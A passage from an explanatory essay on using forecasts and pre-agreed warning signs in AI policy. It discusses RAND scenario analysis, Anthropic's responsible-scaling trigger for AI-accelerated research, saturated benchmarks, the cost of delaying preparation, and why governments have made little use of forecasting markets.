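A bigger problem for AI is that nobody has a validated model of how its abilities will change society, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models wrote most of the report's first draft, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.) *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes the AI scenarios modelled so far as "much more illustrative than comprehensive". A test of 1,000 AI futures could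 therefore look thorough even if all of them relied on the same guess about how quickly employers replace staff. The analysts in the insurance case couldn't predict Congress either, but they varied their guess and found that the decision depended on it. People could vary their guesses about employers in the same way.

### Agreeing on warning signs in advance

The revised water plan did better largely because the agency would decide beforehand what to watch and when to act. People who disagree about AI can agree on a similar plan. Someone who expects slow progress gives up little by accepting strict rules that apply only after a clear sign of rapid progress, because she doesn't expect to see one.

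Sarma and colleagues suggest two such signs: AI systems that complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. If either appeared, planners would have to revise any plan that assumes AI will take a long time to match people. The first may come soon. If the best model could do 27-hour tasks with 80% success in September 2026, and that length doubles every 131 days, the length would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, around April 2027. This estimate is rough, because AI has done much worse on real research work than on such tests.

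The right sign to act on depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what an AI system can do, even before its release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to build the system for delivering it years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the signs.

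Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a response. AI has passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to define a threshold in advance and to agree on its importance when AI crosses it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want warning signs to prompt a fresh assessment. This is more flexible, but it also lets officials who never wanted to act reassess the evidence and do nothing.

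### A trigger in practice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. The trigger is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Otherwise, the company must "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase. If models normally become nine times better in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the rate would make them 81 times better in a year, which is two years' normal progress.

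Anthropic plans to respond with ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review, but not with an automatic pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that approach in February 2026, partly because it thought a pause by one company could leave less careful developers to set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. A company can therefore drop a pause trigger that it set for itself.

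Even with a numerical threshold, people found it hard to tell whether Anthropic had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the full report and calculated that the company's figures implied 1.97. It thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

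Because the trigger covers expectations, Anthropic doesn't have to wait for proof, which may come too late. The company admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check its expectations, because it kept METR from publishing forecasts about future models. A trigger that depends on a forecast also brings back the disagreement that triggers are supposed to avoid.

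### When the measure fails

Triggers can also fail because a test stops being informative. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a set of exam questions on which forecasters in the 2022 tournament tried to predict AI scores. The best score rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, close to the human expert score of roughly 90%. Since then, the leading models have scored so similarly that the test barely separates them.

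Anthropic (2026) had this problem when assessing the risk that its models could help people make biological weapons. By February its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

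Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards even in unclear cases. Other groups could agree on a similar rule in advance, so nobody can use a broken test as a reason to wait. Sarma and colleagues also recommend watching several signs at once and keeping some test questions secret. The signs also have to appear early enough to act on. If a government needs three years to reform unemployment insurance, but rising unemployment gives it only one year's warning, the reform will come two years late.

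### What waiting costs

People who disagree often compromise by preparing now and deciding later. Whether this works depends on how much they lose by waiting. Suppose mass unemployment would do $100 billion of damage, and a $20 billion retraining system would prevent half of it. The government could spend $1 billion now to pass the necessary laws and hire a few staff, then build the system only if it sees a warning sign. The table compares each choice with doing nothing.

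| Choice | If mass unemployment comes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system now | +$30 billion | −$20 billion |
| Prepare and wait, if the delay does no harm | +$29 billion | −$1 billion |
| Prepare and wait, if the late system prevents only $30 billion of damage | +$9 billion | −$1 billion |

If the delay does no harm, preparing is best at any probability from about 3% to 95%, so officials who say 5% and 60% can agree on it. If the late system prevents only $30 billion of damage, preparing is best only between 10% and 47.5%. The official who says 5% should then do nothing rather than prepare, and the one who says 60% should build the system now. These figures also assume that the warning always comes if it is needed and never comes if it isn't.

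Acting early has downsides that are easy to miss. Sarma and colleagues note that rules can favour big companies over small ones and delay useful defensive tools, and that nobody can count the research projects that were never started. But if dangerous AI arrives before anyone has prepared, the damage could be severe. They recommend starting with measures that would be useful whether AI advances slowly or quickly, such as experts inside government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international talks. Even these may not be ready in time if human-level AI arrives within a few years, as some company leaders expect.

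It also matters whether people can reverse a decision. A government can lift a ban on publishing a powerful model, but nobody can recall the model once people have downloaded it. This is a reason to be more careful about publication, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban, because every year of delay also harms the people who would have used the model.

### Do decision makers use forecasts?

American intelligence agencies paid for some of the best-known forecasting research and then made little use of the forecasts. From 2010 they ran an internal prediction market where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that finished intelligence reports cited such forecasts only about twice a year. No agency would take over the market permanently, and its funding ran out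 in 2020. The agencies also sponsored the tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. They used the project's training material, but nobody interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to include the project's forecasts in finished reports.

The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals and sorted their answers by the obstacles they mentioned.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
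|---|---|
| Analysts had no career incentive to use the forecasts, or saw them as a threat | 60% |
| Decision makers weren't interested in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| People didn't know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The system was hard to use | 8% |
| People couldn't see the reasoning behind the forecasts | 8% |

These shares are approximate, because the interviewees were asked how to make new forecasting programmes permanent, not why the old ones had failed. The interviewees also all knew about the programmes already. Some analysts may have had good reason to doubt the market's accuracy. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) disputes a study that found the market more accurate than ordinary reports. Those reports often lacked numbers, so five outside analysts had to estimate the probabilities they implied, after giving their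 own forecasts on the same questions.

Senior experts also have little to gain from giving numbers. Tetlock said at a June 2026 conference that a high-status forecaster can at best tie in a contest, and risks losing status if they are wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, *How should policymakers use forecasting*, 2026).

*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by a former policy lead at the UK Treasury, reports that Britain also closed its internal forecasting market. According to the essay, officials who check a minister's papers often send back raw percentages as too technical. It also argues that forecasters spend weeks wording questions that no minister has asked, while senior officials often don't know which risks they should be looking at. At the conference, Karger similarly urged researchers to start with the questions that policymakers care about.

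Even a forecast on the right subject may not help someone choose. Sarma and colleagues think decision makers neglect forecasts partly because a single probability doesn't show how a decision would change the odds. *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, a 2026 defence of forecasting research, concedes that researchers still struggle to tailor forecasts of what would happen under different policies to decision makers' needs.

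The former Treasury official thinks numbers are most useful in meetings, where people can otherwise hide behind words such as "likely". The official considers small gains in accuracy less important than two people in the same room discovering that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart. They can then work out the break-even probability and see whether the gap affects what they should do.
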